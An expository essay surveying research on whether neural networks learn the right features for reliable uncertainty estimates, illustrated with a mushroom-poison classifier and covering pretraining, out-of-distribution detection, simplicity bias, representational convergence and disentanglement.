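*Reliable prediction* illustrates the method with 100 experts who predict how a person would answer a question. If the predictions of all the experts with a good record are within a small margin of one another, the system answers. Otherwise, it asks the person. The system eventually learns which experts to rely on, provided one of them is good. But results of this kind are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small number of experts or a set of linear rules.

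Another proposal, *Ambiguity Detection*, raises the same objection to KWIK and suggests a different remedy. Training would penalize a classifier for the volume of inputs it gives a known label, so that it labels most possible photographs unknown. The team would not have to list rival rules, but volume, like density, depends on how they measure and weight the features. The original KWIK framework lets an adversary choose the inputs, so *Ambiguity Detection* is mistaken in its other objection, that KWIK requires independent draws from one source.

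AI safety researchers call it model splintering when a system moves to a finer description of the world and an old concept breaks into several. Suppose the mushroom team learns to distinguish two red pigments that had looked the same. "Red ones are poisonous" now has at least three versions, depending on whether the first pigment, the second or either one indicates poison. The old rule doesn't determine which version to use, so this is a good time for the system to ask. Someone who had known about both pigments from the start could have put all three versions on the list. But a system that only updates the weights of a fixed list can't represent a distinction that is missing from it. The guarantees for a fixed list don't cover how the list should grow when a concept splinters.

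### Which unknown features the method catches

The red mushroom without spots is the case that best suits a version space. Colour and spots both varied in the training data, and any sensible list of rules includes one for each. The two rules disagree about this mushroom, which triggers a warning. An expert can then find out which rule is right with one or a few tests.

For the mushrooms under oaks, the list must include rules that depend on the surrounding trees. The classifier will then abstain in the oak wood until an expert has labelled enough examples to confirm or eliminate those rules. The team could also add rules that depend on other constant features, such as the weather, the type of camera or the date. But a list that covered every such feature would make the classifier abstain every time, like a detector that flags every novelty. The team has to leave most of them out, and it can't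 tell from the training data which omissions are safe.

Odd gills are a problem for the networks more than for the principle of keeping every rule that fits. A list of rules over photographs can easily include rules about gills. An ensemble that shares one representation loses those rules if the representation leaves out information about the gills, however many output layers the ensemble has. Separately trained networks might keep that information, and penalizing them for agreeing makes this more likely if the unlabelled photographs include some mushrooms with odd gills.

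No version of the method can detect the invisible toxin. If a poisonous mushroom looks exactly like an edible one from the training data, every rule from photographs to labels that fits the data will classify it as edible, so the system won't abstain.

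## Does training on broad data supply the features that matter?

The mushroom classifier has so far learned everything from one pine forest, but few teams would train it from scratch. Most would adapt a network pretrained on millions of varied photographs. Those photographs would include gills, spots, pines and oaks in many combinations, so the network would probably represent these features before it saw any labelled mushrooms.

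The main empirical reply to the sceptical position is that training on broad data supplies the features that matter. A feature that never varied in the pine forest has usually varied somewhere in the pretraining data, which leaves far fewer features unknown to the network. Broad data could therefore help with the red mushroom without spots, the oaks and the gills, but not with the toxin that leaves no trace in a photograph.

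### Features that the labels don't require

Even a network with narrow training may represent more than its task requires. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* using artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained networks to name one of these features, then checked whether a linear classifier could recover the other two from the networks' upper layers.

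Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the decoder could recover colour perfectly from some layers, and shape and texture better than chance. Training a network to name one feature, such as shape, made that feature easier to recover and the others harder, though the decoder still did better than chance on them.

One of their experiments closely resembles the pine forest, where redness and spots always go together. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be recovered almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less accurately. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training. The network favoured whichever feature was easier to recover when its weights were still random.

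Difficult features can disappear almost completely from a network's representations. In another experiment, each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones with two features. The easy feature was a simple sum of some of the digits, while the difficult one depended on how other digits combined. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but networks preferred the easy one once it matched 80% of the time. The decoder could reliably recover the difficult feature only if the network was using it, and more flexible decoders did little better. By analogy, a network might fail to represent the gills even if they were a better guide to poison than colour.

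### Retraining the last layer

Results on more realistic photographs are more encouraging. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a collection of images that researchers made by pasting birds onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard version, 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds over water or landbirds on land, so the background is a spurious feature. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of photographs it classified least accurately.

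| Training photographs | Tested on landscapes | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When every training image showed a bird against a matching landscape, the network did badly on birds in the wrong landscape. But on a grey background, it recognized birds almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It represented the birds well but gave too much weight to the landscape.

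These networks may have learned about birds when they were pretrained on ImageNet. To test networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize below. In training, the two halves always matched. The networks then relied entirely on the simple digit, and their accuracy in the worst group was 0% when the halves no longer matched. A linear decoder could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It could not when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck, unless at least a few training pictures broke the pattern.

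If a network represents the right feature but gives it too little weight, retraining the last layer may be enough to fix the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new last layer on a small labelled set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also tested networks that recognized blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points in both cases, because the networks could no longer use the spurious feature where it helped.

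The balanced set is essential to this method. To see why, suppose the mushroom network represents colour as $r_1$, which is 1 for red and −1 for brown, and spots as $r_2$, which is 1 for spotted and −1 for plain. The last layer computes

$$z = a r_1 + b r_2,$$

where $z$ is the logit for "poisonous" minus the logit for "edible". In the pine forest $r_1 = r_2$, so $z = (a + b)\,r_1$ for every training example, and the data can only determine the sum $a + b$. For a red mushroom without spots, however, $z = a - b$. If the sum is 6, weights of 5 and 1 give this mushroom a 98% chance of being poisonous, while weights of 1 and 5 give it a 2% chance. The network represents both features perfectly, and its training data still don't determine the answer.

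Engineers often add a penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ to keep the weights small. With the sum fixed at 6, the penalty makes both weights 3 and the estimate 50%. That seems suitably cautious, but the estimate depends on the scale of the representation. If the network recorded colour as 2 and −2 instead, the same penalty would give weights of 2.4 for colour and 1.2 for spots, and the estimate would be 97%. A real network's scale comes from its earlier training, which had nothing to do with poison. A few labelled mushrooms with only one of the two features would show how much each feature matters.

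Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such examples, and note that nearly all competing methods use them too, at least for tuning. They also mention a later method that doesn't need a balanced set. It holds back some of the training data at random and gives more weight to the examples the network does badly on. This can work for Waterbirds, where 5% of the training photographs break the pattern, but the pine forest has no exceptions to hold back.

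### What pretraining contributes

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether special training methods teach networks better features or only better weights in the last layer. One leading method concentrates on whichever group the network currently handles worst. On Waterbirds, its accuracy in the worst group was 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the last layer of both networks was retrained on balanced data, the special method scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%, so the special method had improved the weights but not the features. Across six collections of images and text, no such method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points once the last layer had been retrained.

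The choice of pretraining made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained only its last layer on balanced Waterbirds photographs. It reached 94% accuracy in the worst group, and training the whole network on Waterbirds beforehand raised this only to 94.3%. This strongly supports the idea that broad data can supply the features for a narrow task. But many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well networks learn features.

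Pretraining alone worked less well for images that don't resemble ordinary photographs. On satellite images, which a network has to sort into 62 types of building or land use, training on the task itself improved the features of every network tested. The best accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world was 50.6%, a record at the time. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

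### Detecting unfamiliar inputs after pretraining

Better features should also help a system recognize inputs unlike its training data. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained language models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then gave them other kinds of text, such as newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware. They set the confidence threshold so that the system flagged 95% of the other texts, and measured how many film reviews it flagged by mistake. Flagging texts at random would give a false-alarm rate of 95%. Older models without this kind of pretraining often had rates close to or above 95%, and nearly 100% when the other texts were newsgroup posts. Pretrained transformers always did better than chance, although their confidence did not cleanly separate reviews from other texts.

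The amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference. BERT, one of the pretrained transformers, learned from about 3 billion words and word fragments. Some of the older models did worse even though they used existing word representations derived from 840 billion.

A year later, pretraining greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar photographs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The best earlier method had an AUROC of 0.85. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22k) reached 0.96 with the Mahalanobis distance. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar photographs follow two bell curves of the same width, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar photographs would miss 20% of unfamiliar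 ones, down from 57%. Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and reached an AUROC of about 0.96. On a harder task with DNA sequences, pretraining a transformer raised the best AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the earlier methods also used different networks. A ResNet, an older type of network, scored only 0.82 on the photographs with the same pretraining data. Labels also mattered, since a transformer pretrained without them scored 0.89, while one pretrained with them scored 0.93 and was about equally accurate on the familiar classes.

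Li and colleagues later tested whether larger models and more data would remove the failures they had found in ImageNet classifiers. Their largest model was a version of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels on a huge collection of internet images. They also tested CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. The table shows the share of foreign photographs that three networks missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The first figure in each cell uses the top probability, and the second uses whichever of four output-based scores missed the fewest.

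| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 77%, 77% | 66%, 52% |
| CLIP, large version | 69%, 63% | 54%, 44% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 56%, 45% | 48%, 33% |

Broad pretraining clearly helped, but the best detection score for the largest DINOv2 model still missed nearly half of the images in ImageNet-OOD. The linear oracle, which is trained on out-of-distribution examples that a real detector wouldn't have, did better on the same representation, but its AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this error to features that don't distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution photographs. The error fell extremely slowly as models grew.

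The best detector also performed far worse than the oracle, and scale did not close the gap. Much of the gap disappeared when Li and colleagues used foreign photographs to select the most useful directions for the Mahalanobis distance. The larger models represented many of the necessary features, but the detectors could not isolate them.

Replacing a network can make a detector worse. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared eight methods that work with an already trained classifier. One method, which enlarges the numbers in the representation before computing a score, had an AUROC of 0.90 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but 0.69 with a vision transformer. The AUROC of a related method fell from 0.90 to 0.23, which means it usually rated photographs unlike the training data as more familiar than photographs like it. Both methods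 rely on the numbers in the representation never being negative, which is true of ResNet-50 but not of many newer networks. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of pretraining, but it is a reason not to assume that a better representation will improve a detector.

### Were the test inputs really unfamiliar?

A photograph can be foreign to a task's training data but still resemble images used in pretraining. Fort and colleagues' foreign photographs showed everyday subjects such as dogs, cats and trucks, which are also among the thousands of classes in ImageNet-21k. Their detector had to flag a dog as outside the 100 classes in its current task, but the network had already been trained on many pictures of dogs.

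The overlap is even more direct in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, which compared 54 models. Among the most accurate models, detection of ImageNet-OOD depended strongly on the pretraining data. AUROC was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, although their accuracy on familiar photographs was almost the same as the others'. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, so these models had already trained on the collection it was drawn from.

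This affects what we can infer about epistemic uncertainty from a high AUROC. Hofman and colleagues explain that researchers use OOD detection to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty because an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the clearest case of ignorance. After broad pretraining, many of the inputs that benchmarks treat as foreign come from distributions the model has seen. It is hard to establish which inputs do come from unseen distributions when nobody can search all of the pretraining data.

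A defender of pretraining could answer that broad data help precisely through this overlap, by leaving fewer things unfamiliar, and that a detector that works because the network has seen dogs before still works. This seems right for a team whose users will photograph ordinary mushrooms. The benchmark results are a reasonable guide for that team, provided the pretraining data cover those mushrooms about as well as ImageNet-21k covers dogs. They are a poor guide to a species that no one has photographed, or to an instrument whose images look nothing like photographs. The sceptical argument still applies to these cases, with the pretraining data in place of the pine forest.

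### Having a feature and knowing that it matters

Even if the pretraining data were so broad that the network represented every visible feature of a mushroom, the classifier would still need information about which features indicate poison. The algebra of the last layer shows that the pine forest data can't provide this information, and pretraining provides it only if the pretraining data also contain evidence about poison.

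Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the landscape in the Waterbirds photographs, with the bird as the spurious feature, and got similar results. Either feature can be the relevant one, depending on what the user wants to know, so no representation of the photographs could determine in advance which one matters. In their experiments on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the background helped identify the object, and a last layer that learned to rely on it less was slightly less accurate on those photographs.

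In a detection example from Fort and colleagues, a transformer pretrained only on ImageNet-21k separated sunflowers, turtles and cars well in its representation. But when sunflowers and turtles were among the familiar classes and cars were unfamiliar, its Mahalanobis distances did not clearly set the cars apart until it had also trained on the familiar classes. The features that distinguish cars were already present after pretraining, and the further training changed how much they affected the distances.

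Pretraining can provide some evidence about which features matter. Learning to name mushroom species under many kinds of tree encourages a network to ignore the trees. A team that knows that poison depends on the species can then expect the classifier to work in an oak wood. The pretraining labels show that trees don't matter for naming species, and the team's knowledge of biology connects species with poison. Without that knowledge, the team would have to assume that whatever was irrelevant in pretraining is irrelevant to poison too. Hermann and Lampinen warn that pretraining may also suppress features that a later task needs. For example, learning to name species would encourage a network to ignore signs of decay, even if decay makes some edible mushrooms harmful.

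The strongest practical argument for pretraining is that it lets models use information about relevance with much less additional data or training. When Fort and colleagues added one labelled photograph from each of the ten foreign classes, AUROC rose from 0.96 to 0.987. With ten per class, it was above 0.99. They also gave CLIP, which can compare an image with written labels, only the names of the familiar and foreign classes. It detected the foreign photographs with an AUROC of 0.948, without training on any of them.

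A mushroom team could use the same approach by typing in the names of the poisonous species that grow in the next valley. The names are an inductive assumption about what the picker will find, so this success is compatible with the sceptical argument. But it is hard to call the assumption strong, since any local field guide could supply it. The approach is less useful for a species the guide omits, because a photograph of it may match an edible species' name better than any of the poisonous ones.

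## Is there a reason to expect learned features to be the right ones?

Field guides and pretraining collections don't cover species that nobody has recorded. Still, several researchers have given general reasons to expect networks to learn the right features. Some argue from the simplicity of the world, and others from signs that different networks come to represent it in the same way. If these reasons are good, a network may already contain the assumption needed for an informative uncertainty estimate, and the mushroom team would not have to supply it.

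### Simple data and simple rules

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the no-free-lunch averages don't describe our world, because nearly all possible labellings are far more complicated than real ones. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the string of bits $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

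There are too few short programs for most strings to have one. For a random string of $n$ bits,

$$P\big(K(x) \le n - k\big) \le 2^{1-k}.$$

Suppose a coin toss decided the label of each of 5,000 mushrooms. The chance that some program at least 100 bits shorter than the list of labels could output that list would be less than one in $10^{29}$.

Real labels are much easier to compress, and a trained classifier can do the compressing. Suppose two people have the same photographs and the same classifier, and one wants to send the other the labels. With a suitable code, the message takes at most

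$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i) + 2$$

bits, where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If that probability is always 95%, each label costs 0.074 bits, and 5,000 labels cost about 370 bits instead of 5,000. If the second person doesn't have the classifier, the message must include it too, so there is a saving only if the classifier takes up less than about 4,600 bits.

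Networks have far too many weights to serve as a short description of the labels, so Goldblum and colleagues first compressed the networks. For most of the datasets they tried, the compressed network and the encoded labels together took up much less space than a direct list of the labels. These datasets included tabular data from several fields and the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

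Their other experiments suggest that networks prefer simple rules too. In one, they turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and gave these to networks designed for photographs. Such networks expect neighbouring pixels to be related, which was false here, but they still predicted the labels well. A bound on the error explains most of this success. If a rule takes $K$ bits to describe, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its error rate on new draws exceeds its error rate on $n$ training examples by at most

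$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a 100-bit rule, 5,000 mushrooms and $\delta = 5\%$, this is 8.5 percentage points.

They also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences produced by short arithmetic expressions. For example, $(2 + i) \times i$ produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the expressions got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more. GPT-2, an earlier model, produced simple repeating patterns far more often than complicated ones even when its weights were random, so the preference doesn't come only from training.

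This is a convincing reply to anyone who takes the no-free-lunch averages as a forecast. It also gives an informative answer about the oak wood, because "Red ones are poisonous" is shorter than a rule that adds an exception for oaks. If the exception takes 20 more bits, and each extra bit halves a rule's prior weight, the longer rule gets about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. The pine forest data fit both rules, so a system with this prior would be almost certain that red mushrooms under oaks are poisonous. In effect, it assumes that a feature that never varied in the data doesn't matter. Whether this confidence is justified depends on how often such features do matter, which the pine forest data can't show.

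Simplicity helps less with the red mushroom without spots, because the colour rule and the spots rule are about equally short. Which is shorter may depend on the programming language, as with green and grue. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems a learner can't learn from unfamiliar inputs on which a trained model fails. Their bound, like the earlier one for a finite set of rules, covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

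### When the simplest feature wins

A preference for simplicity can also make a network ignore good evidence. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on artificial data with several features, each enough to predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from that feature alone. In one dataset, a single cut-off on the simplest feature separated the labels, while the labels alternated in bands along each of the other features.

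Randomizing a feature so that it no longer gives any information about the label shows whether a trained network used it. Randomizing the simplest feature reduced the network's AUC to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while randomizing all the complex features left it at 1.0. The result was the same for three types of network, and adding further complex features did not change it.

For a mushroom picker, a network that uses only one feature could be worse than one that breaks ties badly. Suppose colour, gills and smell all predicted poison perfectly in the forest, and a new mushroom has the colour of an edible one but the gills and smell of a poisonous one. Two of the three features suggest it is poisonous, but a network that uses only colour would call it edible, and so would every member of an ensemble with the same preference.

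A preference for simpler rules can still leave some weight on more complex ones. If only two rules fit the data and one is three bits longer, a Bayesian who halves a rule's weight for each extra bit gives 89% to the shorter rule and 11% to the longer, and can warn the picker when the two rules disagree. The networks had the preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues recommend, but they behaved as if the shorter rule had all the weight, without the uncertainty that should go with that preference.

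It is harder to say how often this happens with ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supplied one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. In the Waterbirds experiments, by contrast, networks kept the birds in their representation even though the landscape alone predicted every training label. Harm can also occur without a misleading shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a network can serve one group worse than another, even when the groups are equally common, because one of them is more complex for that network.

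### Do different networks find the same features?

If networks with different designs and training data all learned the same features, those features might reflect the world rather than the accidents of training. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging in this way, toward a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of a truer world.

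To compare two networks, they look at which inputs each one treats as similar. Suppose a team has 1,024 mushrooms, each with a photograph and a written description. For mushroom $i$, let $N_{\text{img}}(i)$ be the ten mushrooms whose photographs are closest to its own in a vision network's representation, and $N_{\text{text}}(i)$ the ten whose descriptions are closest in a language model's. The score for this mushroom is

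$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{10},$$

and the alignment of the two networks is the average score. If the networks typically share three of the ten neighbours, the alignment is 0.3. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more. They also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models were more closely aligned with vision networks, even though most of the networks were trained on only one kind of data. The highest alignment was only about 0.16, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

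They give three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best one, and a preference for simplicity narrows the choice further. The first reason is the most relevant to the odd gills. A network that had to name species, judge freshness and recognize habitats could hardly ignore gills, even if colour were enough to detect poison. But this reasoning applies only to general-purpose systems, and Huh and colleagues accept that a specialized one may rely on shortcuts.

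Their mathematical argument shows what the networks would converge on. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In an idealized world, such a network ends up with a representation in which the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \ln\frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If 4% of forest scenes contain a red cap, 10% contain a birch and 2% contain both, the two occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. If every event has exactly one photograph and one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures and text, so both networks arrive at the same similarities.

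The theorem is about what occurs together, and in the pine forest redness and spots always do. Broader data would include places where one appears without the other, but even then the PMI would show only which things occur together, not which of them is toxic.

### Testing the convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) criticize the measurements themselves in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointing out that some scores rise with the size of a network even if there is no real similarity. Representations with more dimensions have more room for accidental correlations. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so two networks with 30 layers each have 900 chances to match by luck.

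To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and recorded the scores that resulted. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

for a measure with a maximum of 1. A raw score of 0.40 with $\tau = 0.30$ becomes 0.14. After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs mostly lost their upward trend. The correlation between one of them and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. A detector that relies on distances can't take much comfort from this.

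In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question how much the agreement about neighbours means. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%. In such a small collection, two networks may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

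Enlarging the collection to 15 million captioned pictures reduced the overlap between pictures and text among the ten nearest neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks, or of language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between pictures and text stayed steady when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed ten neighbours. The two kinds of network therefore agree about broad categories but much less about fine distinctions. Recent language models also did not follow the earlier trend in which models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were more closely aligned with vision networks.

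Almost any network will place a mushroom nearer to other mushrooms than to cars, but a mushroom picker needs finer distinctions, such as whether its cap or its gills make it like the poisonous ones. The evidence on these finer distinctions is mixed. When Koepke and colleagues compared how networks rank similarities within a single ImageNet class, the agreement between pictures and text was 77–85% of the agreement between vision networks.

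Strong agreement between vision networks wouldn't show that they had found the relevant features either. Koepke and colleagues expect some agreement simply because the networks learn from overlapping internet data. The networks may also share mistakes, and if they converged completely, the members of every ensemble would agree even when they were wrong.

Philosophical critics also question what the shared representations represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks are aligned but rejects the claim that they converge on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't solve the disjunction problem, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about what fixes a representation's content. If part of a network responds to every mushroom that is red, spotted and poisonous, it could represent any of these properties,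 or "red or spotted". Finding the same part in a hundred networks wouldn't show which of these it represents.

A network can produce good results without being well organized internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that each produced the same picture of a skull. People bred one over many generations by choosing images they found interesting, and ordinary training produced the other. The bred network had separate, reusable parts for different aspects of the picture, but in the trained network these were broken up and tangled together. Kumar and colleagues suspect that such tangling does the most harm where training data are sparse, though their experiments used only toy networks.

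### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggests that the structure of the physical world leads different learners to similar features. His 2021 natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. For example, a box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on the rest of the room. The second claim is that these small summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and the third is that a wide range of learning systems would find them too.

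Wentworth later made this more precise with the idea of a natural latent. Suppose $X_1$ is the cap of a mushroom, $X_2$ its gills and $\Lambda$ its species. The species is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Once we know the species, the cap gives no further information about the gills.
2. Either the cap or the gills would be enough to identify the species.

Suppose another system explains the connection between cap and gills with a different hidden variable $\Gamma$, so that cap and gills are independent given $\Gamma$. By the second condition, $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Given $\Gamma$, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent but always equal, which is possible only if they are constant for each value of $\Gamma$. So $\Gamma$ determines the species, and any system that explains the connection in this way must contain information about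 the species.

This is a reason to expect different learners to share some concepts, and the result holds approximately if its conditions do. But it assumes that both learners have the same joint distribution of caps and gills. In the pine forest, the type of mushroom is also a natural latent of colour and spots, since each feature identifies it perfectly. For a red mushroom without spots, colour indicates one type and the lack of spots indicates the other, so no value of the latent fits both. The theorem doesn't determine which feature to trust. A system that checked for such conflicts could at least abstain.

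The evidence for the hypothesis is still mostly indirect signs, such as the alignment between networks, and theorems about idealized systems. The finding that pictures and text share broad categories fits the hypothesis well. The weaker agreement on details is harder to interpret, because the hypothesis can be true even if some distinctions aren't natural. For example, a good summary may leave out whether a mushroom is poisonous, especially if toxicity varies within a species.

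### What unlabelled data can't determine

Much of the work on convergence assumes that learning recovers the hidden causes of the data. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) observes that most recent methods for aligning representations make this assumption implicitly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee that a model recovers these causes in a disentangled representation, where each number corresponds to one underlying factor, such as the amount of pigment or the size of the cap.

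The idea of the proof is that different sets of factors can generate exactly the same photographs. Suppose pigment $z_1$ and size $z_2$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Define two mixed factors,

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$w_1$ and $w_2$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Each pair determines the other, so a program that draws mushrooms from $z_1$ and $z_2$ has a counterpart that draws them from $w_1$ and $w_2$. The two programs are equally likely to produce any given photograph, so we can't tell them apart however many photographs we have. If the factors don't follow bell curves, we can first use their percentiles to convert each into one that does, then mix them in the same way.

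The choice affects which mushrooms look unfamiliar. Suppose a detector flags any mushroom with a factor more than two standard deviations from the mean. A detector that uses pigment and size flags a mushroom with $z = (2.5, 0)$ because of its pigment. A detector that uses the mixed factors accepts the same mushroom, because those factors are about 1.77 each. For a mushroom with $z = (1.5, 1.5)$, the first detector accepts it and the second flags it, since $w_1$ is 2.12.

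Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling the factors requires inductive biases about both the model and the data. In their experiments, they could not identify the well-disentangled models without some supervision. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

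Additional information can rule out the mixed factors. Suppose the team visits a second forest where pigment has a standard deviation of 2 and size still has one of 1. If pigment and size remain independent there, the covariance of the mixed factors is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_1, w_2) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z_1) - \operatorname{Var}(z_2)}{2} = \frac{4 - 1}{2} = 1.5,$$

so they are no longer independent. A team that assumes the true factors are independent in every forest can therefore reject them. Theorems on nonlinear independent component analysis extend this idea to more complicated kinds of mixing, though they need further conditions and usually more environments.

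Interventions can serve the same purpose. If a chemist bleaches the cap of a mushroom, its pigment changes but its size doesn't, whereas both mixed factors change. More generally, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but imply different effects of an intervention. Paired samples can help in a similar way. Two photographs of the same mushroom taken a few days apart may show a change in size but not in pigment.

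Each remedy requires the team to know something about how its data was produced, such as that the bleach affected only the pigment. Even if a remedy separates pigment from size perfectly, the team still has to find out which of them indicates poison. Of the remedies, only the intervention could easily be used for that too, if the chemist also tested whether the bleached mushroom was still toxic.

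### Features for a purpose

The laboratory's labels might also be the wrong target. Suppose the laboratory tests for one fast-acting poison, but the picker also wants to avoid mushrooms that slowly damage the kidneys. Ten networks could learn the laboratory's labels perfectly, represent the same features and agree about every mushroom. Because the networks never disagree, their measured epistemic uncertainty would be zero, but the picker would be as uncertain as before about whether a mushroom would damage her kidneys.

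In *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* (2023), Charlie Steiner wanted error bars for an AI model of human values that rates how good a situation is. The usual measures of epistemic uncertainty shrink as models trained with the same procedure converge on the same answer. Steiner argues that they leave out uncertainty about which training procedure to use and about how to find the relevant feature inside a network. For example, one could use a single method to search a dozen networks for the direction that represents dogs and measure how much the results vary, but this wouldn't show whether the method finds the right thing.

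He suggests treating training as communication, in which people use data and a choice of network to convey what they want and the system remains uncertain how to interpret them. He admits he doesn't yet know exactly what such an uncertainty estimate should look like, and nobody has ground-truth labels for human values. The mushroom team is better off because it could order another laboratory test, though it has to know what it cares about before it can choose one.

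### An assumption without its error rate

Simplicity is the best supported of these assumptions, and networks have it built in. It is also a strong assumption, even though it doesn't specify any feature, because it gives almost no weight to the possibility that the oaks matter. The success of machine learning suggests it is often a good assumption.

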